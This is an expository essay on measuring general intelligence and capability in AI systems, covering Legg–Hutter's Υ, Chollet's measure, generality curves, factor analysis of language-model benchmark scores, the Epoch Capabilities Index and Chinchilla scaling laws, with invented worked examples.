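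The same thing happens in a small prediction problem. Suppose a program sees two binary digits and has to predict a third. Whatever it predicts after 00, it will be right for either 000 or 001 and wrong for the other, and the same holds for the other three pairs. Every program therefore gets four of the eight strings right. But if 000 and 111 each get a quarter of the total weight and the other six strings share the remaining half equally, a program that repeats the last digit scores two thirds, while one that predicts the opposite digit scores one third. If 010 and 101 get the extra weight instead, the two scores swap. A benchmark that counts twenty tasks equally doesn't avoid the problem, because it gives every other task a weight of zero.

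Legg and Hutter's Υ is a weighted sum, so success in one environment makes up for failure in another, and a gain in a 10-bit environment counts as much as a gain 1,024 times as large in a 20-bit one. *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) objects that the simplest problems get very high weight, and that the formula uses the probability of an environment where it should use a measure of difficulty. Legg and Hutter agree that complexity and difficulty differ, since a very complex environment can give full reward whatever the agent does. They weight by complexity anyway, because Occam's razor is about the complexity of explanations. Tasks that involve human language or tax law probably take very long programs to describe, so they count for almost nothing. Legg and Hutter wonder whether humans would score much higher than some machine learning algorithms, since much of the brain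 is specialized for processing input from the human senses.

The weights also depend on the reference machine, the universal computer used to measure program length. Switching machines changes K by at most the length of a program that translates between the two, which Legg and Hutter expect to be short for reasonable machines. But the weights are powers of two, so a translator of only 100 bits could change a weight by a factor of about 10^30. One could even design a machine on which a very short code starts a game of chess, and Deep Blue might then score higher than the crude learning program. Legg and Hutter concede that changing the machine can change the ranking of agents. They suggest limiting the machine's complexity, and *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) mentions choosing the machine with the fewest states. That would settle which machine to use, but it wouldn't explain why simplicity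 should be measured on that machine.

Legg and Hutter deliberately don't divide by the resources a system uses, as Yudkowsky did. They argue that nobody would call a rat with human-level abilities more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. They treat efficiency as important but separate from intelligence. Their measure, Υ, favors agents that learn from little data, because slow learners miss rewards, but two agents can have the same Υ even if one needs a million times as much compute. In terms of Hanson's production functions, Υ measures an agent's performance at a single, unstated resource budget.

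Nobody can compute Υ exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) calls Υ a theoretical definition unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. Legg and Hutter suggest testing agents on randomly generated environments and replacing K with Levin's Kt, a measure of complexity that accounts for a program's running time as well as its length.

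### Skill relative to knowledge and experience

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, objects to measuring skill alone because developers can produce it with enough training data or built-in knowledge. A person who plays chess well must have learned to, so the skill is evidence of a general ability to learn, but a chess program's skill may come entirely from its engineers. Chollet therefore measures how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

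He separates the system that learns from the program it produces. During training, the system responds to examples of a task and gets feedback. It then produces a fixed "skill program", which has to handle new situations. Let H(a) be the length of the shortest program that outputs a, and H(a | b) the length when b is available for free. Sol is the shortest program that reaches the required skill on the new situations, Train is the shortest one that does as well as possible in training, and IS is the system before training. Prior knowledge P and generalization difficulty GD are then

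P = [H(Sol) − H(Sol | IS)] ÷ H(Sol)

GD = H(Sol | Train, IS) ÷ H(Sol)

P is the share of the solution that the system already contains. GD is the share still missing given both the initial system and the simplest solution to the training examples. Chollet describes GD in words as the share that these two explain, but his formula gives the share they leave unexplained, which is what his argument requires. Experience E adds up how much each training step reduces the missing part of the solution, again as a share of H(Sol).

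In one of Chollet's examples, a program is trained on two points, −0.75 (labelled false) and 0.15 (labelled true). The short rule "true if above zero" fits both but mislabels a new point, −0.1, whose label is true. A program that stores the old points and copies the label of the nearest one labels it correctly, but is longer. A task has high generalization difficulty when the shortest program that fits the training data needs a lot of rewriting to handle new situations.

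The full measure is

I = average over tasks of [ω θ Σ_C p_C × GD ÷ (P + E)]

where θ is the required skill, ω is the value of reaching it, and p_C is the probability of a training sequence C that gets the system there. Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task with GD = 0.4, and both start with P = 0.2. If one needs experience of 0.2 and the other 0.6, their ratios are 1 and 0.5. Building the answer in doesn't help. A system that starts with 90 percent of the solution can have a GD of at most about 0.1, so its ratio can't exceed about 0.11.

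This definition counts informational inputs that Legg and Hutter leave out, but it ignores compute, time and energy, so a system that searches through billions of candidate programs can score as well as one that finds the answer at once. Chollet says researchers could include these three inputs for particular applications. He also divides by prior knowledge, which is a feature of the system rather than an input. That makes sense for comparing learning methods, but not for choosing a tax adviser, since clients want one who already knows the rules.

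Breadth affects the score only through the choice of tasks to average. Chollet defines a system's scope as the valued tasks it can learn to solve, and averaging over each system's own scope would penalize breadth. Suppose one system gets 1 on a single task and can learn nothing else, while another gets 1 on that task and 0.5 on nine more. Averaged over their own scopes, they score 1 and 0.55, but averaged over all ten tasks, with zeros for failures, they score 0.1 and 0.55. A fair comparison therefore needs a common list of tasks, and someone has to choose the values ω and the required skills θ. Chollet accepts this and proposes valuing tasks that matter to humans and benchmarking AI against human intelligence. H is also Kolmogorov complexity, so it cannot be computed exactly either. For practical testing, Chollet designed a set of puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC),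 which assumes only basic knowledge, such as of objects, small numbers and geometry.

### Success plotted against difficulty

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues' 2021 metric is much easier to calculate. They plot a system's average success ψ(h), between 0 and 1, against task difficulty h, and take the area under the curve as its capability:

Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

They measure generality by how sharply the curve falls. For this they need the average difficulty of the tasks on which the system succeeds, written here as D:

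D = (1/Ψ) ∫ h ψ(h) dh

Spread: S = √[Ψ(2D − Ψ)]

Generality: Γ = 1/S

If a system solves every task up to some difficulty and none beyond it, D is half of Ψ, so the spread is zero and generality is infinite. The two invented systems below faced tasks with difficulties from 0 to 10.

| | Success at 0–4 | Success at 4–6 | Success at 6–10 | Ψ | D | S | Γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System M | 100% | 50% | 0% | 5 | 2.6 | 1 | 1 |
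| System N | 50% | 50% | 50% | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.2 |

The two systems are equally capable, but M is five times as general. A user can rely on M for any task of difficulty below 4, whereas N may fail at a task of any difficulty. The curve doesn't show whether N solves all the arithmetic problems and none of the verbal ones or is erratic at both.

This approach also has an economic rationale. If difficulty measures the resources a task requires, solving the easiest tasks first uses the fewest resources to reach a given capability. A system with limited resources would therefore benefit from being general in this sense, as long as easy and hard tasks are equally likely and equally valuable.

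To compare tests with different scales, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues normalize generality to run from −1 to 1. If difficulty runs from 0 to q, the normalized generality is γ = 1 − S²/[Ψ(q − Ψ)], which gives 0.96 for M and 0 for N. A negative value means a system does better on hard tasks than on easy ones.

The metric was applied to people, animals and AI systems. On 23 maze puzzles, 496 people had a mean γ of 0.31, and about 13 percent scored below zero. On letter-series puzzles, 48 people averaged 0.45. Two programs built around arithmetic progressions reached high capability on the same letter-series puzzles but were less general than most of the people. This was because they could solve some difficult series of the kind they were built for but missed simple series of other kinds, which is the specialization such a metric should detect.

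Humans were more capable and more general than macaques and six neural-network designs at recognizing distorted pictures. Capability and generality had a correlation of 0.92 on this task, though Hernández-Orallo and colleagues warn that the experimental set-up may have produced it. In a set of reinforcement-learning exercises, the machines were more general than the humans. Ten rats had to tell new smells from up to 71 earlier ones, and most rats' success hardly depended on the number of smells to remember. Their generality was therefore low, which is evidence against the idea that a rat can remember only a fixed number of smells.

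All of this depends on how difficulty is measured. Some measures use features of the task itself, such as the number of smells to remember, the distortion in a picture or, for the letter series, Levin's Kt. Others use the time a skilled person needs. Difficulty can also be based on test results, so that a task counts as easy if most systems solve it, but then adding many copies of one unusual program to the sample can make the ordinary systems look unusual.

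Tasks that are difficult for one system may also be easy for another. If one system is good at arithmetic and bad at crosswords, and another is the reverse, no single ordering of tasks will show both succeeding up to some level of difficulty and failing beyond it. A scale that suits the first will make the second look less general. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues tried two measures of difficulty in a test of 419 programs that classified iris flowers. Under one, a neural network was the most capable and a type of decision tree the most general. Under the other, two other standard methods, a linear discriminant and a support vector machine, came first.

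The spacing of the difficulty levels matters even when everyone agrees on their order. If one squares every difficulty in the table, M's capability becomes 26 and N's becomes 50. If one takes square roots instead, M's is about 2.2 and N's about 1.6. Calling M and N equally capable therefore assumes that the step from 2 to 3 is as large as the step from 8 to 9. The range of difficulties also affects γ. Adding tasks with difficulties from 10 to 20, all of which N fails, raises N's normalized generality from 0 to 0.67 although its abilities haven't changed.

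The metric also still depends on the choice of tasks. Someone who is perfectly general at letter series may be very bad at cooking, so the metric measures breadth only over the kinds of task in the test.

### Drawing tasks at random

One alternative to testing every task is to test a sample. In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) define generality as a model's expected performance on a task drawn from a probability distribution Q. They argue that this definition requires neither a fixed list of important tasks nor a hidden trait called intelligence. They support it with bounds from the theory of multitask learning, which limit how far measured performance is likely to stray from true performance. They assume that every task in the test is drawn independently from the same Q. Scores on two such tasks can still be strongly correlated across systems, because independence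 here refers to how the tester chose the tasks.

Dhar and colleagues claim that testing on n tasks, with m examples each, reduces the error by a factor of about √n compared with testing on one task, but their derivation doesn't support this. It starts with an error that has two parts, one shrinking as 1/√m because each task has a limited number of examples, and the other as 1/√n because the number of tasks is limited. Their final bound shrinks as 1/√(nm), which leaves out the second part. With 25 tasks and 10,000 examples each, and ignoring other constants, the two parts are 0.01 and 0.2, but the final bound is 0.002. The faster rate can apply to the average over the 25 tested tasks, but more examples of those tasks can't show how a model would do on a new task.

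The sampling assumption is also hard to satisfy. Benchmark designers tend to pick tasks that are easy to score or interesting to test on current models, and users' requests may come from a very different distribution. Somebody has to choose the distribution Q, which has the same role as Legg and Hutter's weights.

Dhar and colleagues also argue that an average isn't enough, because one system may fail only trivial tasks and another only the hardest ones. They therefore adopt the 2021 idea of spread, but their formula measures how far successes lie from their average difficulty. A system that solves everything up to a limit Ψ gets S² = Ψ³/12, whereas the 2021 formula gives zero. By their formula, a system that solves everything up to difficulty 10 would count as less general than one that stops at 5.

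### Whether humans are general

Goldfeder and colleagues call human generality an illusion. In their view, people are good at the tasks that mattered for their evolution and feel general because they can't see their blind spots. Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, since computers play far better. Many animals can also do things that people can't, such as echolocation.

Goldfeder and colleagues report that Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, replied in December 2025 that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis and Musk consider the brain general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have limited time, memory and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. They are right that the resources matter, because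 we can't infer much about what a brain does with the inputs it has from what it could do with unlimited ones.

However, humans can be more general than other animals without being universal. Humans, beavers and chess programs all handle a vanishing fraction of all possible problems, so the size of that space can't show which is more general. Carlsen's losses to computers reflect his skill at one game, while his generality depends on how many other things he can do. Yudkowsky's bee and beaver are more relevant, because people can do the work of both. Echolocation is a fair counterexample, though people have built sonar, and humans are more general if their tools count as part of the system. The comparison still depends on which tasks are chosen, but humans would probably do best on most lists that weren't written to favor one species' specialty.

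Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a system that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. This assumes that every task needs its own share. They acknowledge that learning one task can help with another when the two have a common structure, though tasks can also compete for a model's capacity. Their argument leads them to reject Legg and Hutter's definition as infeasible, since no finite system could do well in every computable environment. But Υ is a graded score, so one agent can score higher than another without doing well everywhere.

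Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing general intelligence with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", the ability to learn to outperform humans at anything humans do and to learn useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure it by how quickly a system learns new tasks, which they consider close to Chollet's definition. They leave open how to decide which tasks are useful, so anyone applying the measure would have to choose them first.

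## Common factors in benchmark scores

An average score over tasks does not show how the scores on those tasks are related. If systems that do well on one task usually do well on the others, a few tests are enough to learn a lot about a system, and a single number may describe it fairly. Studies of language models have mostly found strong positive correlations between scores on different tasks, with averages between about 0.5 and 0.8. It is much less clear that a single ability causes these correlations.

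### Factor analysis on a small table

Suppose four invented systems take three tests.

| | Coding | Translation | Route planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| System T | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| System U | 30 | 50 | 70 |
| System V | 50 | 70 | 30 |
| System W | 90 | 70 | 90 |

The correlation between two tests is calculated from each score's distance from the test's average. The average is 50 on every test, so the distances are −20, −20, 0 and 40 for coding, and −40, 0, 20 and 20 for translation. Multiplying them pair by pair and adding the products gives 1,600. The squared distances add up to 2,400 on each test, so the correlation is 1,600 ÷ √(2,400 × 2,400), or 0.67. Route planning has a correlation of 0.65 with each of the other two. All three correlations are positive, a pattern psychologists call a positive manifold.

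Principal component analysis puts the tests on a common scale and finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between systems, called the first principal component. Here the weights are almost equal, and the first principal component accounts for 77 percent of the variance, compared with the 33 percent expected if the three tests were uncorrelated.

Factor analysis instead assumes that each score has a part that it shares with other scores and a part of its own. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) writes the basic model as

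x = Lf + e

where x is a system's list of scores, f its standing on one or more hidden factors, L the table of "loadings" that connect factors to tests, and e whatever is left over. With a single factor, the correlation between two tests must equal the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.82 for coding, 0.82 for translation and 0.79 for route planning reproduce all three correlations. A squared loading is the share of a test's variance that the factor accounts for, and here the three shares average 65 percent.

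The two methods give 77 percent and 65 percent for the same table, so percentages from different studies are not directly comparable. Three loadings can also match three correlations like these exactly, so a real test of the one-factor model needs a table with more columns.

### From game programs to language models

Hernández-Orallo (2019), in *AI Generality and Spearman’s Law of Diminishing Returns*, analysed a 2015 video-game competition in which 23 programs played games they had not seen before. There were 245 tasks (49 games with five levels each). The average correlation between tasks was only 0.106, and about 58 percent of the correlations were positive. On some tasks no program won, so he added tiny random numbers to the results to make correlations computable, and this noise pulls the average correlation towards zero. Even so, different programs were clearly good at different games,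 and he concluded that the best ones weren't really general-purpose players.

He also tested whether scores correlate less strongly among more able systems, as Spearman had reported for people. Spearman found an average correlation of 0.78 in a low-ability group and 0.47 in a normal one. Neither the game programs nor a set of simple artificial agents showed this pattern.

Language models gave much higher correlations. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, studied 29 models on 27 tasks and found an average correlation of 0.56. They extracted three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, language modeling (predicting the next piece of text) and reasoning. These accounted for 33, 31 and 17 percent of the variance. Models tuned to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning and worse at language modeling, which suggests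 that changing a model can improve its performance on one group of tasks and worsen it on another. However, the three factors fitted the data poorly, scoring 0.70 on a common index of fit for which social scientists usually want at least 0.90.

Ilić and Gignac (2023) used a much larger sample in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. They started with 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, but many were slight variations of one another. They removed models with nearly identical scores, then those with similar names and the same number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). This left 591 models. Two larger samples gave very similar results.

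*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* reports an average correlation of 0.73 between 12 tests, with a general factor accounting for 65.6 percent of the variance. Ilić and Gignac had expected separate factors for fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and specialist knowledge. These four didn't give an acceptable fit, so they settled on the general factor and a second one that combined reading, writing and specialist knowledge. They left open whether the general factor reflects intelligence or achievement, meaning what a model has already learned. Test scores alone can't settle this because, as Chollet argued, skill also depends on experience.

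The *ADELE technical blog* cites the disagreement over whether there is one factor or three as a sign that these studies don't meet the preconditions for discovering the structure of abilities. One precondition is a set of tests that covers most of the relevant abilities, which took psychologists decades to develop for humans. Burnell and colleagues had four tests of raw text prediction, which formed their own factor, while Ilić and Gignac had no such category. The two results also conflict less than they seem to, because Burnell and colleagues' comprehension factor correlated at 0.43 and 0.51 with the other two. One could therefore add a general factor above all three, as psychologists do for human abilities.

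Later studies have mostly supported one strong factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor accounted for 75 percent of the variance in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. The paper treats this partly as a limitation of the benchmarks, since many of them seem to measure the same thing.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Only 19 had taken all five of his main tests, which covered general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, short programming problems and graduate-level science. The first principal component accounted for 90 percent of the variance. After removing this component, he found that seven of the ten correlations between the residual scores were negative, with an average of −0.24. He took this as evidence of specialized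 abilities masked by the general factor.

But the average correlation is close to what the arithmetic would produce anyway. The five tests have nearly equal weights, so each model's remainders add up to about zero, because a model can be above its own overall level on some tests only if it is below that level on others. If the remainders vary by similar amounts, their correlations must average about −1/4. The positive correlations that remained between competition mathematics and graduate science (0.59) and between school arithmetic and programming (0.53) are more informative.

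Krakauer also suggests that the general factor is weakening. Using four tests, he found that the first component accounted for 92 percent of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80 percent among seven from the following months, and 64 percent among those released from September 2024 on, when developers introduced models that reason at length before they answer. The drop to 64 percent is very weak evidence because the last group has only four models, and with so few, the first component would account for at least a third of the variance even if the scores were unrelated.

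### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The best-known measure based on this common dimension is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organization Epoch AI. Benchmarks become useless for comparison once the leading models get nearly everything right, so old and new models have rarely taken the same ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, join the benchmarks together with the formula

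score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

Here C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is the slope, which determines how fast the score rises with capability. In this formula σ is the logistic function, not the elasticity of substitution. The function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns any number into a score between 0 and 100 percent. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent.

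The formula comes from item response theory, which estimates people's abilities from their answers to test questions. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) had already applied that theory to AI systems, with tasks in place of questions. Its version has an extra parameter for lucky guesses, which matters because a model that guesses on a four-option test scores about 25 percent. The ECI uses a model's average score on each benchmark instead of its answers to individual questions, which are often unavailable.

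In the following invented case, the easy test has a slope of 1 and a difficulty of 0.

| | Easy test | Hard test | Estimated capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 73% | 27% | 1 |
| Model Y | 88% | 73% | 2 |
| Model Z | not taken | 88% | 2.5 |

Since σ(1) is 73 percent and σ(2) is 88 percent, the easy test puts X at 1 and Y at 2. X's and Y's scores on the hard test then determine its slope and difficulty. A score of 27 percent means that α(1 − D) = −1, and a score of 73 percent means that α(2 − D) = 1, so α is 2 and D is 1.5. Z's 88 percent on the hard test puts it at 2.5. The formula predicts that Z would get about 92 percent on the easy test, which Z did not take.

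In practice, no set of capabilities, difficulties and slopes fits the scores exactly, so a computer finds the combination that minimizes the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty for extreme values. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out any model with three scores or fewer. The data can't determine where the scale starts or how large its units are, so they fixed both by giving WinoGrande, an old language benchmark, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

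For the public index, Epoch instead rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. By June 2026 Epoch was using 41 benchmarks. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, an ECI of 154, with a confidence interval of 151.5 to 158.4. In September 2026 Epoch put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 167 and estimated that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year. At that rate, the width of Gemini 3 Pro's interval equals about half a year of progress.

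The index predicts actual scores fairly well, accounting on average for 81 percent of the variance on benchmarks with more than 40 results in Ho and colleagues' data. But splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight without adding any information. The newest benchmarks may look harder than they are, because few models have done well on them yet. Developers can also choose which results to publish, although Epoch reduces this problem by running some tests itself.

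Epoch describes the scale as linear, so a gain from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that modeling assumptions determine the size of the intervals, as they do for IQ. Epoch's scale assumes a logistic curve, and another S-shaped curve could rank the models in the same order but space them differently. This affects claims about the speed of progress, such as Epoch's finding that growth in the best score accelerated by 90 percent in April 2024. When Ho and colleagues tested their own method for detecting accelerations on simulated data that had none, it still reported an acceleration 38 percent of the time on average.

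### What remains after the first dimension

The ECI formula gives each model a single capability. Fitting it by adding up separate errors treats those errors as unrelated, an assumption psychometricians call local independence. Under this assumption, two benchmarks may correlate strongly across all models, but among models with the same capability, a high score on one does not make a high score on the other more likely. If it does, the benchmarks share something besides general capability, and counting them as independent evidence makes the estimate look more precise than it is.

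A single general factor does not always explain all the correlation between tests. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) found one general factor in Hugging Face's leaderboards, but the model fitted well only when it allowed extra correlations between particular tests. One such pair was GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and MMLU-Pro, a hard test of knowledge in many subjects. Models that did unusually well on one for their overall level tended to do so on the other, probably because both depend on recalling facts accurately.

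The ECI's prediction errors also have a pattern. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the ECI predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. On a test of recognizing places from images, several Claude models did worse than predicted, while Google's Gemini models did better.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analyzed this pattern using principal component analysis. The first component accounted for about half the variance, and all its weights were positive. The second had positive weights for tests in which a model operates a computer or does office work, and negative weights for tests of vision and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on the second component were all Claude models, so Epoch named it "Claudiness". This component was only slightly larger than those that appear in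 random data, and the remaining components looked like noise. Epoch filled in missing scores using those of similar models, which may have made the data look more regular than they are.

Epoch's figure of half the variance is much lower than Krakauer's 90 percent, but Epoch used many more benchmarks, all from 2023 or later. A few popular tests can easily miss a dimension on which models differ. In a separate comparison, Krakauer found a correlation of only 0.04 between programming and MMLU-Pro scores, though few models had scores on both.

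Epoch considers two explanations for the first component. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, and improving that ability raises scores on all of them. In the "contingent" world, each ability needs separate work, but customers want models that can do many things, so developers work on all of them. Both worlds would produce nearly the same table of scores. Epoch takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's investment in coding agents did not also make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

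### Correlation without a general ability

Psychologists have argued about a similar question for over a century. Krakauer distinguishes a general factor, which is a statistical summary of test scores, from a general ability that causes those scores. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that test scores can produce a general factor even when no general ability causes them.

In Thomson's model, tasks draw on many small skills that are independent of one another. Suppose there are 1,000 skills, all varying equally between systems, and each task uses a random 500 of them. A system's score is the sum of its strengths in those 500. Two tasks will share about 250 skills by chance. If each skill has a variance of 1, each score has a variance of 500, and the covariance of two scores is the number of skills they share. The correlation is therefore

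r = 250 ÷ 500 = 0.5

No skill affects all the tasks and the skills are uncorrelated, yet every pair of tasks has a correlation of about 0.5. With ten such tasks, the first principal component would account for about 55 percent of the variance. If each task draws on a fraction p of the skills, the correlation between any two tasks is about p. If ten benchmarks each drew on three quarters of the skills, a general factor would account for 75 percent of the variance, the figure in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*.

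A test of local independence would not reveal that the ability is missing either. When all the correlations are nearly equal, a single factor fits them almost perfectly, leaving little residual correlation for the test to detect. A good fit to the ECI formula is therefore compatible with Thomson's model.

In that case, the factor would still help a buyer predict a system's performance on a new task of the same kind. It would roughly measure the total strength of the system's skills, which has a correlation of 0.71 with performance on any task that uses a random half of them. But a developer would have no single thing to work on to improve the factor. Strengthening one skill would help with only half the tasks, and only slightly. This is close to Hanson's picture of thousands of separate modules, and correlations between finished systems can't distinguish it from a general ability.

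Process overlap theory, which Krakauer also cites, gives a larger role to a few central processes, such as controlling attention, that many kinds of tasks need along with more specialized ones. A weak central process limits performance even when the specialized ones are strong.

For an AI system, reading the instructions correctly could have this role. In an invented group, half the systems misread half of all requests and the others misread none. When they read a request correctly, some succeed at coding 60 percent of the time and others always do. The same is true for translation, and skill at one is unrelated to skill at the other. Coding and translation scores then have a correlation of about 0.62 across the group, but zero among the systems that never misread requests. Reading instructions is a real shared cause, but few people would call it general intelligence, and it stops mattering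 once every system does it well. This could also explain why correlations might weaken among more capable systems, although the evidence that they do is poor.

### Shared dates, data and targets

AI systems' scores on different benchmarks also correlate for reasons that mostly don't apply to human test-takers. One reason is that newer models are better at nearly everything. Suppose that in each of two equally large generations of models, coding and translation scores are uncorrelated and have a standard deviation of 10 points. The older generation averages 30 on both tests, and the newer one averages 70. When both generations are analysed together, the gap between their averages adds 400 to the variance of each test and to the covariance. The correlation is then 400 ÷ (400 + 100), or 0.8, although it is zero within each generation.

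Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the same models and found a median correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics benchmarks, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. Epoch warns that correlations tend to be higher when benchmarks cover models from many years, because models released far apart will rank in the same order on almost any benchmark.

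To correct for this, Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysed how far each model was above or below it. The first component's share fell from 90 to 77 percent, and the average correlation from 0.82 to 0.71. Release date therefore explains some of the general factor but far from all of it. The correction doesn't remove differences in size and training compute between models released at the same time, and these can have a large effect. In Burnell and colleagues' sample, the comprehension factor correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of model size. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* warns that a supposed ability factor can be a proxy for scale.

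Most language models also have the same basic design and learn from overlapping collections of internet text. If that text contains many programming examples and few examples of a rare language, most models will have similar strengths and weaknesses. Test scores can then correlate because of what the training data contain, even if the models have no ability that would carry over to other material.

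Developers also know which benchmarks their customers and competitors look at. A developer who trains for all of them raises all the scores together, and if some developers do this more than others, the tests will correlate more strongly. Epoch AI reports some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, optimize for benchmarks more aggressively. The index may therefore understate how far these models are behind.

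Contamination, where test questions end up in the training data, can lower or raise the correlations between benchmark scores. If a model has seen the questions of only one test, its score on that test predicts its other scores less well, which lowers the correlation. But the correlation rises if the models with the most training data have seen more questions from every test. Selective release can also lower correlations. A company that publishes only models with a high average score will publish a weak coder only if it is good at something else, so among published models, weakness in one area goes with strength in another.

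Epoch AI suggests distinguishing the deep world from the contingent one by finding an unusual benchmark that no developer has trained for and checking whether its scores correlate with the general dimension. A strong correlation would be evidence that the ability extends beyond the tasks that developers chose. But outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, so they can't tell which tasks are unusual.

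### A factor describes a population

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues pointed out that a general factor describes a population. Therefore, even if a single ability caused all the correlations, the factor's strength wouldn't measure how general any one system is. In Krakauer's five-test data, adding one model, DeepSeek V3, noticeably changed the weights of the first component.

Two invented populations of AI systems show that a general factor and even performance across tasks can occur separately. In the first, four systems score 20, 40, 60 and 80 on coding and 2, 4, 6 and 8 on translation. The correlation is 1, so one factor accounts for all the variance, but every system scores ten times as high on coding as on translation. In the second, every system scores between 59 and 61 on both tests, and the small differences are random. The correlation is about zero and there is no general factor,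 although each system does almost equally well on both tests.

A system's score on the factor doesn't measure its generality either, because it describes the system's overall level. In the table of four systems, U scored 30, 50 and 70, but a system with 50 on all three tests would have almost the same score on the first component. The ECI has the same limitation. Epoch says that a highly specialized model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its field, but a model that is mediocre at everything could also get a low ECI.

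Epoch's separate indices for fields such as mathematics and software engineering give some information about evenness. A model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155 does as well at mathematics as a typical model with a general index of 160, but less well than that model on other benchmarks. The size of such gaps across many fields would be closer to a measure of generality than the ECI is. It would still measure evenness relative to other AI systems, since their results determine which benchmarks count as hard. A person who took the same tests could look very uneven just because people and AI systems find different things difficult.

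## Capability as a function of compute, data and system design

The Epoch index summarizes a system's scores but leaves out the resources its developer used to achieve them. A production function of the kind Hanson proposed would relate the two. In *Modeling Progress in AI*, Brundage (2015) called for models of AI progress that treat hardware, software and human effort as separate variables, because most claims about progress were too vague to test. The closest researchers have come since then is the scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's performance from its size, training data and training compute.

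### The Chinchilla law

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They summarized the results in the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is not fully predictable. The other two terms are the extra loss from having a finite number of parameters and training on a finite number of tokens.

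The formula can be read as a production function with N and D as inputs and a low loss as the output. Strictly speaking, N, the number of parameters, is a feature of the system. But training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations (FLOP), so a developer with a fixed compute budget who wants a bigger model has to train it on less text. Hoffmann and colleagues used their results to design Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about as much compute as training Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters, on only 300 billion tokens.

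The published constants were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the training runs from the positions and colors of the dots in a published chart and refitted the formula.

| | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 |
| Corrected | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2,085.43 | 0.3658 |

Hoffmann and colleagues' fitting program averaged the errors instead of summing them, so it stopped before finding the best fit. Stopping early also made their margins of error far too narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that such precision would have required about 600,000 training runs. Hoffmann and colleagues also rounded β to 0.28 in their paper, which is enough to inflate the data term by about 13 percent at 100 billion tokens.

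With the corrected constants, the formula gives Chinchilla a loss of 1.817 + 0.0815 + 0.0752, or 1.974. A developer who wants the same loss from a smaller model, which takes less compute to run, can use the formula to calculate how many training tokens that model needs.

| Parameters | Tokens for the same loss | Training compute, compared with Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1 |
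| 35 billion | 3.6 trillion | 1.3 |
| 17.5 billion | 29 trillion | 5.2 |
| 8.75 billion | no number is enough | – |

In the last row, the size term alone is 0.168, which is more than Chinchilla's two terms combined. Data can therefore replace parameters only up to a point. Because α and β are nearly equal, the formula is close to a CES function with ρ ≈ −0.36 and an elasticity of substitution of about 0.74, which is between the elasticities of the harmonic and geometric means.

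With the original constants, however, the 35-billion-parameter model would need only 1.8 times Chinchilla's tokens and 8 percent less compute, so Chinchilla would have been too big. Those constants imply an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter, while the corrected ones imply about 20, the ratio that Hoffmann and colleagues used and that their two other methods supported.

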